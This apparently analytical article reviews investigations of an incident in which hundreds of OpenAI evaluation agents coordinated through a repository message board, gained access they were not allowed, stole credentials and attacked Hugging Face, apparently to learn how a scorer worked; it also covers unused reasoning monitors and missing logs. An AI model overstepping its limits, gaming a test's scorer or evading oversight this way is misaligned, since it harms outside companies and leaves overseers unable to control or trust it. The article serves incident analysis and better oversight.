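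GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk, though probably not the ordinary errors. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of those errors, but no team could have read the material in six days.

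The broader descriptions of the agents' goals and how well they coordinated are the least certain findings, because these descriptions depend heavily on which passages the software selected.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to investigate without the message board or the agents' transcripts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion. Analysis agents then examined a log of more than 17,000 events. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reports that these analysis agents used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Hugging Face ran itself, and finished in hours rather than days. Running the model in-house also kept the log, which contained stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

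Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in a code sandbox that the attackers had used, and matched them to its own platform's logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 of the actions on 11 July, when the investigators also found the most activity on the board.

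Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account, so a log of only successful actions would have left out most of the attack.

The quoted passage calls the attacker "the agent", but the transcripts and the board showed about 700 participants. It also infers that the aim was to steal the test solutions. The actions alone fit that explanation, but they equally fit an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this, since it reports that most agents already had the correct answer but believed they also had to show that they had obtained it properly. OpenAI's technical report still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

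### OpenAI's account and the warnings it missed

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, from the first file agents wrote to the repository in April to the attack on OpenAI's own systems in July. It also explains how the two companies realised they were investigating the same event before anyone had reconstructed the full sequence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same outside account.

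Earlier records had already pointed to the problem.

- In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the repository had failed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed the tests two days later, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the message board was.

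Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this history. Staff had already seen the activity in May and June without recognising what it meant, so more detailed logs would not have been enough.

OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they would perform on a new one.

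### Scope and independence

Much of the published criticism concerns OpenAI rather than the outside investigators. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises gaps in the company's monitoring and governance and argues that its report leaves wider questions about industry standards unanswered. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also points to matters that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general asked the company for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, which can compel a company to produce records that METR and Redwood could only request.

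The terms of the outside investigation raise similar concerns. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the transcripts and the model that read them, and could redact the result. Those dates excluded the first message boards in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June, which the public might reasonably consider one of the most important questions.

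The redactions also cover parts of the method. For example, the report gives an estimate of how much activity the resets erased, but OpenAI removed the explanation of how the investigators estimated the length of each reset, so outside readers can't check that step.

In a footnote on their independence, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They still stand by their substantive claims, and they praise OpenAI for bringing them in early and answering their requests.

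This answer is candid, but readers can't tell from it which decisions were affected. A neutral third party could keep the successive drafts and OpenAI's comments for later review, even if some details had to stay confidential.

The investigators also challenged OpenAI, telling it that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test of its own and supplied about four times as many transcripts. The first set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigation was originally planned as a fixed two-day visit, which would have relied on that set and ended before anyone had measured how much was missing.

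### Records that would have shortened the work

The investigators spent much of their time recovering details that OpenAI's systems could have recorded during the runs.

| What the investigators lacked | What they did instead | A record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The time of each action | Estimated it from moments when agents saw a clock | The harness's time on every tool call |
| The author of each board entry | Searched the transcripts | A separate login for each run, with its ID in the repository's log |
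| The readers of each entry | Had a model look for signs of reading | A log of reads as well as writes |
| Activity erased by resets | Estimated how much was missing | A numbered transcript stored outside the container |
| A second record of what ran | Looked for signs of falsification in the transcripts | Operating-system logs that the agents couldn't reach |
| The board as it stood before 20 July | Looked for attempts to edit or delete messages | Dated copies of the repository, stored elsewhere |
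| The reason many agents stopped early on 12 July | Left the question open | A reason for stopping in each session's final record |

A separate login for each run would probably have saved the investigators the most work. OpenAI originally gave its agents a shared login for the repository, and after the rebuild they could create message directories without logging in. With a run ID on every entry, the investigators could have listed all the agents on the board with a simple query. On the first day, they could have requested the right transcripts and seen which ones were missing.

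Exact timing would have been the next most useful addition to the transcripts. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so at least some were recorded elsewhere.

A run ID and a time might take 40 bytes, so adding them to all 1.2 million entries would have required only about 50 megabytes. Recording every read would have taken more space, because agents checked the board repeatedly, but that log could have shown which agents had seen the stolen credentials before they joined the attack.
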